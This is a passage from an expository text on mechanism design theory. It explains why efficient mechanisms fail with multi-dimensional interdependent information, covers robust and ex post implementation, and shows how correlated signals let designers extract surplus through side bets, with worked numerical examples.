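These mistakes did limited damage because staying in is often right for someone in bidder 3's position. Kirchkamp and Moldovanu calculate that if this person never dropped out and the others played their equilibrium strategies, the ascending auction would choose the right winner in a fraction (1 + α)/2 of cases. The fraction for the sealed auction in equilibrium is 1 − α/2. Both are 75% at α = ½, but at α = 0.9 they are 95% for the ascending auction and 55% for the sealed one. A large advantage for the ascending auction at high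 α therefore does not show that people solved the harder problem.

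## Why does multi-dimensional information rule out efficiency?

The efficient auctions in the last section relied on each bidder's private information being a single number. But a drilling company usually knows both its own costs, which matter only to itself, and the result of its seismic test, which also matters to its rivals. When agents hold two or more such numbers, an efficient mechanism usually does not exist, however much money an outsider is willing to put in.

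### A private part and a common part

Maskin pointed out the problem in 1992. In a simple version of his example, each of two bidders knows a private part p and a common part c. The good is worth p₁ + c₁ + c₂ to bidder 1 and p₂ + c₁ + c₂ to bidder 2. The common parts add the same amount to both values, so the good should go to the bidder with the larger private part.

Suppose one type of bidder 1 has p₁ = 0.6 and c₁ = 0.2, and another has p₁ = 0.2 and c₁ = 0.6. The good is worth 0.8 + c₂ to both types. If bidder 2's private part is 0.4, the first type should win and the second should lose. But if signals are independent, both types have the same beliefs about bidder 2, so any given report brings them the same expected payoff. A mechanism therefore cannot give one type a reason to make a report that the other would not also want to make.

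This argument has a small gap, because two types that are indifferent between two reports could still choose different ones. Dasgupta and Maskin close the gap by assumption, considering only equilibria in which types with the same decision problem behave the same way. Jehiel and Moldovanu close it with calculus. Bidder 1 cares only about the sum t = p₁ + c₁. Its expected payoff is a convex function of t, and its chance of winning is the slope of that function. A convex function has a single slope at all but countably many points, so for almost every t, all types with that sum must have the same chance of winning. Efficiency would require that chance to depend on p₁ alone.

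The problem remains even if each bidder's information has only a slight effect on the other. Suppose the values are p₁ + c₁ + bc₂ and p₂ + c₂ + bc₁, where b is a small positive number. Bidder 1 still cares only about the sum p₁ + c₁, but the efficient decision also depends on c₁ separately, because c₁ affects bidder 2's value. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that full efficiency is impossible for any such b. However, the loss can be small. If c₁ and c₂ lie between 0 and 1, giving the good to the bidder with the larger sum loses at most b.

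### One payment for each number

In Maskin's example, two numbers affect the value of a single outcome, winning, and the mechanism has only one payment for that outcome. Jehiel and Moldovanu's main theorem shows that even a separate payment for each number usually doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose two companies have to choose route A or route B for a shared pipeline, and only company 1 has surveyed the ground. Its survey gives route A a score of x and route B a score of y, both between 0 and 1.

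| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1's value | 2x | y |
| Company 2's value | 0.5x | y |
| Total value | 2.5x | 2y |

The designer can attach a payment to each route and let company 1 choose. If company 1 receives m more for choosing B, it chooses A whenever 2x − y is above m. With x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the border between its two choices is a line with slope 2. The efficient border, where 2.5x = 2y, has slope 1.25. Changing m shifts company 1's border but doesn't change its slope, so the two borders never coincide.

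For example, route A is worth 0.4 more than route B to company 1 whether the scores are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.8. But the total value is 0.35 higher on route A in the first case and 0.1 higher on route B in the second. Company 1 has the same reason to choose A in both cases, whatever the payments are. Offering it lotteries over the routes doesn't help, because its preferences among them still depend only on 2x − y.

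As in the used-car example, VCG payments fail here because they would depend on scores that only company 1 knows, and company 1 would exaggerate those scores.

### The theorem

Jehiel and Moldovanu extend this reasoning to any number of agents, all of whom may have private information. Each agent's signal contains one number for each alternative, and that number affects everyone's payoff if the alternative is chosen. Payoffs are weighted sums of the signals. The numbers within one agent's signal may be correlated, but different agents' signals are independent.

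Take one agent, *i*. Let sₖ be its number for alternative k, aₖⱼ the effect of that number on agent *j*'s payoff, and Aₖ = Σⱼ aₖⱼ its effect on the total. If an efficient mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible for agent *i*, then

aₖᵢ / aₘᵢ = Aₖ / Aₘ

for any two alternatives k and m that can tie for the highest total value. The left side is the rate at which the two numbers substitute for each other in agent *i*'s own payoff, and the right side is the rate at which they do so in the total. In the pipeline example, the two rates are 2 and 1.25.

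The proof begins with the agent's expected payoff. Let qₖ(r) be the probability of alternative k if agent *i* reports r and the others are honest. An agent with true signal s then expects

Σₖ aₖᵢ sₖ qₖ(r) + a term that depends only on r.

The last term contains the agent's expected payment and the effect of the others' signals on its payoff. For any fixed report, the expression is a linear function of s. An honest agent gets the highest value of these functions at every s, so its expected payoff U(s) is convex.

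A small rise in sₖ benefits the agent only if alternative k occurs, so

∂U/∂sₖ = aₖᵢ qₖ(s).

These slopes form the gradient of U. If the signal were a single number, the only requirement would be that the slope never falls as the signal rises. With several numbers, the slopes must also fit together. Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this to climbing a mountain, where the height gained does not depend on the path. Raising sₖ first and sₘ second must increase U by as much as raising them in the opposite order, so the cross-derivatives are equal:

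aₖᵢ ∂qₖ/∂sₘ = aₘᵢ ∂qₘ/∂sₖ.

In an efficient mechanism, a small rise in sₘ takes probability away from alternative k only when k and m are almost tied for the highest total value. Let T be the probability density of such ties. Since the total value of m rises at rate Aₘ, qₖ falls at rate AₘT. Similarly, qₘ falls at rate AₖT as sₖ rises, with the same T because the ties are the same. Substituting these rates into the equation above gives aₖᵢAₘ = aₘᵢAₖ, which is the theorem's condition.

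With two alternatives, the conflict is easy to see directly. Suppose company 2 now has a survey of its own, and let q be the probability of route A given company 1's scores. The probability of route B is 1 − q, so equality of the cross-derivatives becomes

2 ∂q/∂y = −∂q/∂x.

This means that q stays constant when x rises by 1 and y by 2, that is, along lines with a slope of 2. Efficiency requires route A whenever 2.5x − 2y exceeds a number that depends on company 2's survey, so q must also be constant along lines with a slope of 1.25. A function that is constant along both sets of lines is constant everywhere, but an efficient decision has to vary with company 1's survey.

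### When the condition holds

Unlike the condition for one-dimensional signals, this one is an equation, so almost any change in the weights breaks it. With the other weights in the pipeline example unchanged, it holds only if company 2's value from route B is exactly 0.25y. The impossibility is therefore generic, meaning that the weights satisfying the condition form a set of measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would satisfy it with probability zero. The loss of efficiency can still be tiny, as it would be if company 2's value were 0.26y, because the two slopes would then be almost equal.

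Two important cases satisfy the condition. With private values, an agent's signal has no effect on anyone else, so Aₖ = aₖᵢ and the two rates are equal. This is why the VCG mechanism works however many numbers a signal contains. The condition also holds if an agent's signal affects everyone equally under each alternative. If the routes were worth 2x and y to company 2 as well, company 1 would choose the efficient route without payment.

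Some sales of several goods can also be efficient, according to *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005). If values add up across goods, no bidder cares what its rivals win, and each bidder's information about each good is a single number, the seller can hold a separate generalized Vickrey auction for each good. *Efficient Auctions With Common Values* (2018) constructs an efficient auction for bidders with multi-dimensional information, but only for a restricted class of valuation functions.

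The European sales of third-generation mobile licences, which Jehiel and Moldovanu use as an illustration, met none of these conditions. Telecom firms had their own estimates of network costs, future demand and regulation. Licences in different countries were worth more together, because a firm could offer one service across borders. A firm's profits also depended on which rivals won licences and those rivals' costs. Fixed and marginal costs affect competition in different ways, so a single number could not summarise even a firm's cost information.

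The result does not depend on payoffs being weighted sums. With other continuous valuation functions, the private and social borders can be curves, but they still have to coincide wherever two alternatives tie. The result also does not require a signal to contain a separate number for each alternative. Jehiel and Moldovanu give an example with three alternatives and only two numbers per signal in which the requirements of honesty and efficiency again conflict.

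### Subsidies and independence

The theorem holds even if agents can be forced to take part and an outsider can add or remove any amount of money. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem, by contrast, the only difficulty is funding the rents of traders who can walk away, so a subsidy or compulsory participation restores efficiency. In the pipeline example, payments that depend only on what the agents report before anyone has used the pipeline cannot make company 1 choose efficiently, however large they are.

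Jehiel and Moldovanu call the independence of different agents' signals their most restrictive assumption. Under independence, an agent's true signal affects its payoff only through its own values. If signals were correlated, two types with the same values could have different beliefs about the other agents, and a mechanism could distinguish them by making payments depend on the others' reports. Independence makes no difference when only one agent is informed, as in the first version of the pipeline example, because there are no other reports to use. Dasgupta and Maskin show that their result also holds under a weaker condition, that types with the same decision problem have the same beliefs about the others.

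### Reducing the problem to one number

In Maskin's example, a mechanism that can't separate types with the same sum can at best treat them all alike. Dasgupta and Maskin use this idea to find the second best, by replacing each bidder's signal with a one-number summary and running the generalized Vickrey auction on the summaries.

Suppose all four parts in the example are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let t₁ and t₂ be the two bidders' sums. The common part of bidder 2's sum averages t₂/2, so the good is worth t₁ + t₂/2 to bidder 1 on average. Likewise, it is worth t₂ + t₁/2 to bidder 2 on average. Single crossing holds for these average values, so the auction can give the good to the bidder with the larger sum, at a price of 1½ times the smaller sum.

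The wrong bidder wins a quarter of the time. The winner's private part averages 0.617, compared with 0.667 under the first best and 0.5 if a coin toss decided the winner. The auction therefore achieves 70% of the improvement that perfect information would bring over a coin toss.

The bidder with the larger summary doesn't always win when bidders differ. In Dasgupta and Maskin's oil example, each of two companies knows its own drilling cost and the amount of oil in one half of a tract. Oil sells at a price of 1, and the winner gets the oil in both halves, so efficiency requires the company with the lower cost to win. Company 1's cost is between 0 and 1, and its half contains between 1 and 2 units. Company 2's cost is between 0 and 2, and its half contains between 2 and 3 units. All four numbers are independent and uniformly distributed.

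Each company's summary is the oil in its half minus its cost. Suppose company 1's summary is 1 and company 2's is 1.8. Company 2's half then contains 2.5 units on average, so company 2's cost averages 0.7. Company 1's half contains 1.5 units on average, so company 1's cost averages 0.5. Company 1 should win because its average cost is lower, even though its summary is also lower.

The reduction also works in the pipeline example, with 2x − y as company 1's summary. If only company 1 is informed and the scores are independent and uniform, the second-best payment is 0.3 extra for choosing route B. Company 1 then chooses the wrong route 7.5% of the time, mostly when the two routes have similar total values. Total value averages 1.507. The first-best average is 1.517, and always building route A would average 1.25.

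### When the summary violates single crossing

Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci (2009) point out in *Second Best Efficiency and the English Auction* that the one-number problem may itself have no efficient solution. One of their examples is the sale of a painting to two bidders, each with a private taste for it that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The painting is equally likely to be an original or a fake, and only bidder 1, an art dealer, knows which. An original is worth 2 more to each bidder than a fake.

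Everything the dealer knows can be inferred from the dealer's value, since a value below 1 means the painting is a fake and a value above 2 means it is an original. The painting should go to the bidder with the stronger taste for it. A dealer with a value of 0.9 should therefore usually win, while a dealer with a value of 2.1, whose taste is only 0.1, should usually lose. But the second dealer is willing to pay more for any given chance of winning, so no payments can produce both outcomes.

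Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci show that the second best has to give the dealer the same chance of winning over a range of values, and that an ascending auction achieves this if there are only two bidders. In the example, the dealer stays in until the price reaches the dealer's value. Suppose the other bidder has a taste of 0.7. It gains if the dealer drops out below 0.7, loses if the dealer drops out between 0.7 and 1, and gains again if the dealer drops out between 2 and 2.7. The later gains outweigh the losses, so it stays in until 2.7, even though it will sometimes regret winning. A bidder with a taste below 0.5 does better to drop out when the price reaches its taste.

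As a result, the dealer has an even chance of winning at every value between 0.5 and 2.5. The winner's taste averages 0.646, which is seven-eighths of the way from the average under a coin toss to the average under the first best.

With more than two bidders, no equilibrium of the ascending auction achieves the second best in cases like this one, where a single bidder knows about the common part. If the dealer drops out at 0.9, for example, the others learn that the painting is a fake. All those with a taste below 0.9 then try to leave at once, and the painting may not go to the bidder who likes it most.

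### Three or more relevant alternatives

In an auction of one good, a bidder who doesn't care which rival wins has only two relevant outcomes, winning and losing. A single number can then summarise the bidder's decision problem, however many bidders there are. A single number is no longer enough if the bidder cares which rival wins, or if several different goods are for sale.

Suppose the two companies are also considering a third route, C, with its own score. Company 1's choice now depends on two differences in value instead of one, and the signal space has three borders, one for each pair of routes. The designer cannot set the payments separately for each border. If company 1 gets 0.3 more for B than for A, and 0.2 more for C than for B, it must get 0.5 more for C than for A, even though 0.1 might be best for those two routes alone. Raising the payment for one route moves its borders with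 both of the others, so the designer has to weigh the mistakes at all three borders together.

Dasgupta and Maskin avoid this difficulty by assuming that the same summary works for every set of goods. One of their examples is an auction of power plants in which everyone knows each plant's output and costs, and each firm has private information only about the future price of electricity. A single number then summarizes a firm's private information for every combination of plants. They acknowledge that the assumption is much more restrictive with several goods than with one.

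Without it, Jehiel and Moldovanu describe the second best as a search over the convex payoff functions that a mechanism could give the agents. The gradients of these functions determine how often each alternative occurs, and the designer looks for the functions that give the highest average total value. The related problem of maximizing revenue leads to a partial differential equation, which researchers have solved only in special cases.

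## What can be implemented without knowing the agents' beliefs?

Much of mechanism design assumes that the designer knows what the agents believe about each other. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism, for example, charges the company v²/200 for reporting a value of v, because that is the average loss to an owner whose value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. Suppose the company's own value is 20, and it has learned that the owner's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 50. Leaving aside a payment that its report does not affect, if it reports 20, it gets the tract 40% of the time and gains 8 − 2 = 6 on average. If it reports 40, it gets the tract 80% of the time and gains 16 − 8 = 8 on average. It therefore exaggerates, and sometimes buys the tract from an owner who values it more.

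The economist Robert Wilson criticised this kind of assumption in 1987, arguing that game theory treated too much as common knowledge, including "one agent's probability assessment about another's preferences or information". In *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2012) add that practitioners often reject theoretically optimal mechanisms because these mechanisms depend on details that no designer will have.

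### From all beliefs to ex post incentive compatibility

An ex post incentive-compatible mechanism works whatever the agents believe. In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris asked whether a rule that works under any beliefs must be ex post incentive compatible, even if the designer can ask agents about their beliefs and make payments depend on the answers.

If a rule can be implemented whatever the agents believe, it can also be implemented ex post, provided that it assigns a single outcome to each set of signals and nothing restricts the payments. The possible beliefs include certainty, so consider an agent who is sure that the others' signals are s₋ᵢ. The average in this agent's Bayesian condition has only one term, so the condition is the same as the ex post condition at s₋ᵢ. The payments that keep the agent honest under this belief therefore also work ex post at s₋ᵢ,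 and repeating the argument for every s₋ᵢ gives a full set of ex post payments.

*Robust Mechanism Design* (Morris and Bergemann 2004, an earlier version of the paper) shows that the designer can get agents to reveal their beliefs. This does not help, because the designer must still separate agents who have the same beliefs but different signals.

The equivalence can fail if payments must balance, because the agents' payments are derived separately in the argument and may not sum to zero. It can also fail if the designer would accept any of several outcomes, since the choice among them can then depend on the agents' beliefs.

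The VCG mechanism for private values and the generalized Vickrey auction for one-number signals both meet the ex post condition.

### Why only constant rules survive

*The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves that when values are interdependent and signals are multi-dimensional, the only deterministic rules that are ex post incentive compatible for generic valuation functions are those that choose the same outcome whatever the agents' signals are. This also rules out inefficient deterministic rules that respond to the signals, which the Bayesian theorem in the last section did not.

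The proof concerns the boundary between signals that lead to different outcomes. Take two agents and two outcomes, A and B, and let each agent's signal contain two numbers. If, for a given report by agent 2, two of agent 1's reports led to the same outcome but different payments, agent 1 would never send the one that paid it less. So agent 1's payment can depend only on the outcome and agent 2's report. Agent 1 therefore faces a price m₁(s₂) for having A instead of B, and agent 2 likewise faces a price m₂(s₁).

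Let dᵢ be agent *i*'s value for A minus its value for B. Each agent must prefer A on one side of the border and B on the other, so on the border both are indifferent:

d₁(s₁, s₂) = m₁(s₂) and d₂(s₁, s₂) = m₂(s₁).

Now suppose s₁ moves along the border while s₂ stays fixed, so that one number in s₁ rises and the other falls. Agent 1's price stays the same, so d₁ must too. The move must also leave d₂ − m₂ unchanged. The two numbers in s₁ must therefore substitute for each other at the same rate in d₁ as in d₂ − m₂.

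The designer has some freedom because m₂ can vary with each of the two numbers in s₁. But that gives only two quantities to choose at each s₁, while the rates have to agree for every s₂ that puts s₁ on the border, and those s₂ form a curve. For most valuation functions, no choice of the two quantities achieves this. If signals are single numbers, there is no trade-off within a signal, so there are no rates to match.

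An example shows how the conflict arises. Two bidders have signals (p₁, c₁) and (p₂, c₂), all between 0 and 1. The good is worth p₁ + c₁c₂ to bidder 1 and p₂ + c₁c₂ to bidder 2, and one of them must get it. Suppose c₁ rises by a small amount x. To keep bidder 1 indifferent between winning and losing, p₁ must fall by c₂x. The good is now worth c₂x more to bidder 2, so bidder 2's price must rise by c₂x to keep it indifferent too.

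Bidder 2's price can depend only on p₁ and c₁, yet this condition must hold for a range of values of c₂, so the price must be K − p₁ for some constant K. By the same reasoning, bidder 1's price is K − p₂. At these prices, both bidders want to buy when p₁ + p₂ + c₁c₂ is above K, and neither does when it is below K.

The theorem applies only to generic values and, as Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023) note in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, does not cover values that are sums of separate terms for each agent's signal. In Maskin's example from the last section, the good is worth p₁ + c₁ + c₂ to bidder 1 and p₂ + c₁ + c₂ to bidder 2. Suppose the bidder with the larger p + c wins, and bidder 1 pays p₂ + 2c₂ if it wins. Bidder 1 then gains from winning exactly when its p + c is larger, whatever anyone believes. This is no longer possible if c₁ + c₂ is replaced with c₁c₂.

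### When the designer almost knows the beliefs

Requiring a mechanism to work under every belief may be too cautious. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2012), in *Locally robust implementation and its limits*, require only that it work for beliefs close to a known benchmark.

A rule can be implementable for all beliefs close to a given one without being ex post incentive compatible. Suppose A is worth s₁(3s₂ − 1) more than B to agent 1, and the rule chooses A when s₁ is above a cutoff z. If agent 1 believes that s₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of 3s₂ − 1 is ½, so a higher s₁ makes A more attractive. Charging agent 1 a price of z(3s₂ − 1) for A then makes truthful reporting optimal, and this remains true if the belief changes slightly. But the rule is not ex post incentive compatible, because when s₂ is 0, a higher s₁ makes A less attractive.

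The example works because, with one-number signals, honesty requires only an inequality, and this one holds by enough of a margin that it still holds when beliefs change slightly. When signals contain several numbers, honesty also requires the cross-derivatives from the last section to be equal on average under every belief near the benchmark. One such belief puts slightly more weight on a particular signal of the other agent, so the equality must also hold at that signal. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu conclude that almost no valuation functions in the class they study, where values are bilinear in the two signals, allow even a locally robust rule. Their result assumes that the rule responds smoothly to signals or has a well-behaved border.

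### Letting the seller keep the good

In the example with values p₁ + c₁c₂ and p₂ + c₁c₂, one of the bidders had to get the good. *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* (Bikhchandani, 2006) shows that some non-constant rules can be implemented ex post if the seller may keep the good.

A bidder who cares only about its own purchases is indifferent between losing to a rival and seeing the good go unsold. Only bidder 1's incentives therefore constrain the border between "bidder 1 wins" and "nobody wins", so no rates have to match. The 2006 theorem assumes that each agent cares about the difference between any two outcomes. Such indifference is rare in the theorem's space of valuation functions but normal in most markets.

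Bikhchandani's rule offers each bidder a price that depends only on the rival's report. In the example, bidder 1 can buy at p₂ + c₂ and bidder 2 at p₁ + c₁. Since c₁ is at most 1, p₂ + c₂ is the most the good could be worth to bidder 2. If bidder 1 is willing to pay that much, bidder 1 must have the higher value, and bidder 2 will not want to buy at its own price. Both bidders do best by reporting honestly, whatever they believe.

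The drawback is that the good often goes unsold. Suppose bidder 1's signal is (0.5, 0.2) and bidder 2's is (0.4, 0.8). The good is worth 0.66 to bidder 1, whose price is 1.2, and 0.56 to bidder 2, whose price is 0.7, so neither buys.

Lowering the prices to p₂ + c₂² for bidder 1 and p₁ + c₁² for bidder 2 leads to more sales. Bidder 1 then buys only if p₁ − p₂ is above c₂² − c₁c₂, and bidder 2 only if p₂ − p₁ is above c₁² − c₁c₂. Both can never buy, because adding the two conditions gives 0 > (c₁ − c₂)², which is impossible. In the numerical example, the prices fall to 1.04 and 0.54, and bidder 2 buys the good even though bidder 1 values it more. Bikhchandani proves that any ex post incentive-compatible rule that improves on the first rule must sometimes give the good to the bidder with the lower value.

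The table shows how the rules perform if all four numbers are independent and uniformly distributed and the good is worth nothing to the seller. The rules do not use these distributions.

| Rule | Chance of a sale | Chance that the lower-value bidder wins | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 100% | 0% | 0.917 |
| Prices p + c² | 88% | 8% | 0.819 |
| Always give the good to bidder 1 | 100% | 50% | 0.750 |
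| Prices p + c | 61% | 0% | 0.597 |

The first rule achieves 65% of the first-best value, less than always giving the good to bidder 1. Its main advantage is that the winner has no reason to resell to the loser. The rule with lower prices reaches 89%. No other ex post incentive-compatible rule does at least as well as this one for every set of signals and better for some, though another might have a higher average.

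Bikhchandani's general construction requires a weak form of single crossing for each number in a bidder's signal. It extends to many bidders, and to several goods if no bundle is worth more than its parts are worth separately.

The impossibility result holds for collective decisions such as the pipeline route, where each company cares which route is chosen. For goods that matter only to their owners, Bikhchandani has shown that robust rules exist, but not that they are close to efficient in general. If bidders care very slightly about what their rivals get, the impossibility result technically applies again, but he points out that honesty is still approximately optimal under his rules.

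### Less demanding forms of robustness

In 1987, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proposed a weaker requirement called posterior implementation. Each agent's strategy must remain optimal after the agent sees whatever the mechanism reveals. This is ex post implementation if the mechanism reveals every signal, and Bayesian implementation if it reveals nothing.

*Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the difference with a second-price auction in which the bids become public. The values are again p₁ + c₁c₂ and p₂ + c₁c₂, and the signals are independent and uniform. Each bidder bids the good's average value to it, assuming its rival made the same bid. Rivals who bid around 0.8 have an average c of about ½, so a bidder with p = 0.5 and c = 0.6 bids 0.5 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.8.

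Suppose the rival wins with a bid of 0.85. The loser still estimates the good is worth about 0.8 to it and doesn't regret losing. But if it learned that the rival's signal was (0.4, 0.9), it would know the good was worth 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.04 to it, and would wish it had bid more. The auction satisfies the posterior condition because the bid alone doesn't reveal which combination of p and c produced it.

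If both bidders in the auction always bid p + ½c, which is close to the equilibrium in the middle range of bids, the average value is 0.900, or 98% of the first best. However, the bidders need the right beliefs to choose ½. Posterior implementation means they won't regret their bids once the bids are public, but it doesn't protect a designer who is wrong about their beliefs.

Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris (2011), in *The robustness of robust implementation*, give a reply to the impossibility theorem that covers all beliefs. Suppose the common part matters only slightly, so that the good is worth p₁ + εc₁c₂ to bidder 1 and p₂ + εc₁c₂ to bidder 2, where ε is small. If one bidder must get the good, only constant rules are ex post incentive compatible, however small ε is. But in an ordinary second-price auction, the surplus lost is at most ε. Each bidder knows its value is between p and p + ε, so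 it has no reason to bid outside that range. The winner's p is therefore at most ε below the loser's, and the common part is the same for both.

This does not contradict Bergemann and Morris's equivalence, because the winner may depend on the bidders' beliefs when their private components are close. In those cases the designer accepts either winner instead of requiring one outcome for each set of signals. Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris prove a more general version for problems that are close to well-behaved ones with one-dimensional signals. The sudden collapse to constant rules thus occurs under exact ex post implementation, and a designer who accepts a small loss can avoid it when the problem is close to a solvable one.

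### Decisions without payments

Committees, courts and legislatures usually cannot pay their members to be honest, and they use the same rules for many problems in which members' beliefs differ. Feng and colleagues show that ex post implementation can fail without payments, even when each signal is a single number.

In one example, two agents choose between a safe option worth 0 to both and a risky one worth s₁ + βs₂ to agent 1 and s₂ + βs₁ to agent 2, where the signals s₁ and s₂ lie between −1 and 1. Let β = ½ and s₁ = −0.3. If s₂ is 0.8, both agents prefer the risky option. If s₂ is 0.4, agent 1 prefers the safe one but agent 2 still prefers the risky one. If a rule chose the risky option in only one of these cases, agent 2 would have a reason to lie in the other. A rule that gives agent 2 no reason to lie must therefore choose the same option in both.

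Similar steps connect every combination of preferences. For instance, when s₂ = 0.2, agent 1 prefers the safe option whether s₁ is −0.3 or −0.6, but agent 2's preference differs between the two cases. The rule must again choose the same option in both, and repeating this argument shows that it must always choose the same option. Even letting agent 1 decide alone fails, because agent 1 would sometimes regret its choice after learning s₂.

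The argument works for any β strictly between 0 and 1. This excludes β = 0, where values are private and each agent knows its own preference, and β = 1, where the agents always agree. Feng and colleagues' general theorem requires only two things wherever one or more agents are indifferent between two options: at least one of those agents has a preference that depends on another agent's signal, and these two agents' preferences are not perfectly aligned nearby.

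Payments solve the problem in this example. If each agent receives (1 − β) times the other's signal whenever the two choose the risky option, each gains s₁ + s₂ from it. Both then want the efficient decision, so neither has a reason to lie.

When payments are unavailable, lotteries can sometimes replace them. Lotteries do not help with only two options, but Feng and colleagues add a third option worth −1 to both agents. By varying the probability of this option with the reports, the rule can lower each agent's expected payoff much as a payment would. This can make honest reporting optimal while the probability of the risky option rises with both signals.

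## Does correlation between the agents' information remove the obstacle?

The theorems that rule out efficiency for a buyer and a seller, and for agents with multi-dimensional signals, assume that different agents' signals are independent. But two companies that test the same tract for oil will rarely get independent results, so a company that finds oil should expect its rival to have found some too. A designer who knows how each signal changes an agent's beliefs about the others' signals can make lying expensive by using bets on the others' reports.

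### A bet that only liars lose

Suppose two companies each have a test result that is equally likely to be high or low, and the two results match with probability 0.7. A company that reports "high" receives 3 if the other also reports high and pays 7 if it doesn't. If the other company is honest, a company with a high result that reports it truthfully gets 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0 on average. A company with a low result that reports "high" has only a 30% chance of a match, so it loses 4 on average. To deter false reports of "low", a company that reports "low" receives 3 if the other also reports low and pays 7 if it doesn't.

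If the probability of a match is 0.5 + e, the bet can pay k(0.5 − e) for a match and cost k(0.5 + e) otherwise. An honest company still breaks even on average, and a liar loses 2ek on average. To make a liar lose G, the designer must set k = G/(2e), so the stakes grow in proportion to 1/e. In every bet in this table, a liar loses 4 on average.

| Probability of a match | Gain if reports match | Loss if they differ |
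|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.51 | 98 | 102 |
| 0.501 | 998 | 1,002 |

In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) extended their 1985 result and showed exactly when a seller can use such bets to earn as much on average as if it knew every bidder's value. Suppose the drilling rights are worth 100 to a company with a high result and 60 to a company with a low one, and the seller holds a Vickrey auction. A company with a value of 60 makes no profit. A company with a value of 100 makes 40 if its rival's value is 60 and nothing otherwise, so it makes 12 on average.

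The seller now requires every bidder to accept the same side bet. The bidder receives 9 if its rival reports 60 and pays 21 if its rival reports 100. On average, this bet breaks even for a bidder with a value of 60 and costs a bidder with a value of 100 its whole profit of 12. A bidder's own report doesn't affect its payoff from the bet, so honest bidding is still a dominant strategy. The seller's average revenue rises from 74 to 86, which is the average value of the rights to the winner.

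### Which beliefs make this possible

A single bet for everyone can always be found if the beliefs that go with an agent's different signals are linearly independent. If agents can choose from a menu of bets, a weaker condition is enough. Let p(s₋ᵢ | sᵢ) be the probability that agent *i* assigns to the others' signals when its own signal is sᵢ. The condition is that no signal's beliefs are a weighted average of the beliefs that go with the agent's other signals:

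p(· | sᵢ) ≠ Σ w(rᵢ) p(· | rᵢ), summing over all rᵢ other than sᵢ, for any weights w ≥ 0.

Suppose company 1's result can be low, medium or high, and it accordingly believes with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 that company 2's result is high. Company 2 has only two possible results. The medium belief is halfway between the other two, so if a bet breaks even on average for a medium company 1, its expected payoffs for the low and high types sum to zero, and they can't both lose money. If company 2 also has three or more possible results, almost all probability distributions satisfy the condition. In general, this requires each agent to have no more possible signals than there are combinations of the others' signals.

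*Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992) extended the result to continuous signals of one or more dimensions, where a menu of bets can recover all but an arbitrarily small part of agents' rents. But strong positive dependence between signals is not enough to guarantee this. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with signal t assigns density 1 + (2s − 1)t to the other agent's signal s, with both signals between 0 and 1. Higher signals make the agent more optimistic about s, but the beliefs at t = 0.5 are again halfway between those at t = 0 and t = 1.

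### Why the impossibility results no longer apply

When values are correlated, a seller who lies about its value and a seller who truthfully makes the same report have different beliefs about the buyer, so the same payments can be worth different amounts to them.

In Myerson's example, the seller's value is 0 or 80 and the buyer's is 20 or 100. Suppose the values are both low or both high with probability 0.55. A seller with value 0 can claim 80 and sell 45% of the time for at least 80, so without bets it needs a rent of at least 36. A buyer with value 100 needs the same. Each of these types appears half the time, so their combined rents average at least 36, which is more than the 33.5 that efficient trade creates on average.

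The designer can close the gap by having the seller make a small bet with an outsider. A seller who reports 80 receives 22.5 from the outsider if the buyer reports 100 and pays the outsider 27.5 if the buyer reports 20. Both sides of the bet break even on average when the seller is honest, but a seller with value 0 who reports 80 loses 5 on average. The rent needed to keep that seller honest therefore falls from 36 to 31, and the average combined rents fall to 33.5, which equals the average gain from trade.

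The multi-dimensional result fails for a similar reason. In the pipeline example, payments for the routes could not separate a type of company 1 with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 from a type with scores of 0.6 and 0.8. But if company 2 has surveyed the same ground, the second type expects company 2 to have a higher score for route B than the first type does, and a bet on company 2's report can separate them.

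### Who takes the other side of the bet?

The budget in these schemes balances only on average. If the buyer takes the outsider's place in the trading example, it collects 27.5 when it reports 20 and the seller reports 80, but pays 22.5 when it reports 100 and the seller reports 80. A buyer with value 100 thinks the seller will probably report 80, so it has an extra reason to claim 20. Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, call this rigging the lottery. In the example, any payments that reduce the seller's temptation to lie increase the buyer's by as much, so payments between the two traders alone cannot make trade efficient. Efficient trade without an outsider becomes possible only when the probability that the values match reaches 0.6. The rents are then no larger than the gains even without bets, and prices of 20,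 50 and 80 for the three efficient trades give neither trader a reason to lie.

A third agent can make balanced bets possible. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both report "high". Agent 3 then reports "high" with probability 60% if both are honest, 40% if agent 1 is lying, and 80% if agent 2 is lying. Agent 2 pays 4 to agent 1 if agent 3 reports "high", and agent 1 pays 6 to agent 2 otherwise. If both are honest, they break even on average. If agent 1 lies, it gets 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 6 = −2 on average. If agent 2 lies, it gets 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −2. Neither can gain by imitating the other's lie, because the two lies move agent 3's reports in opposite directions.

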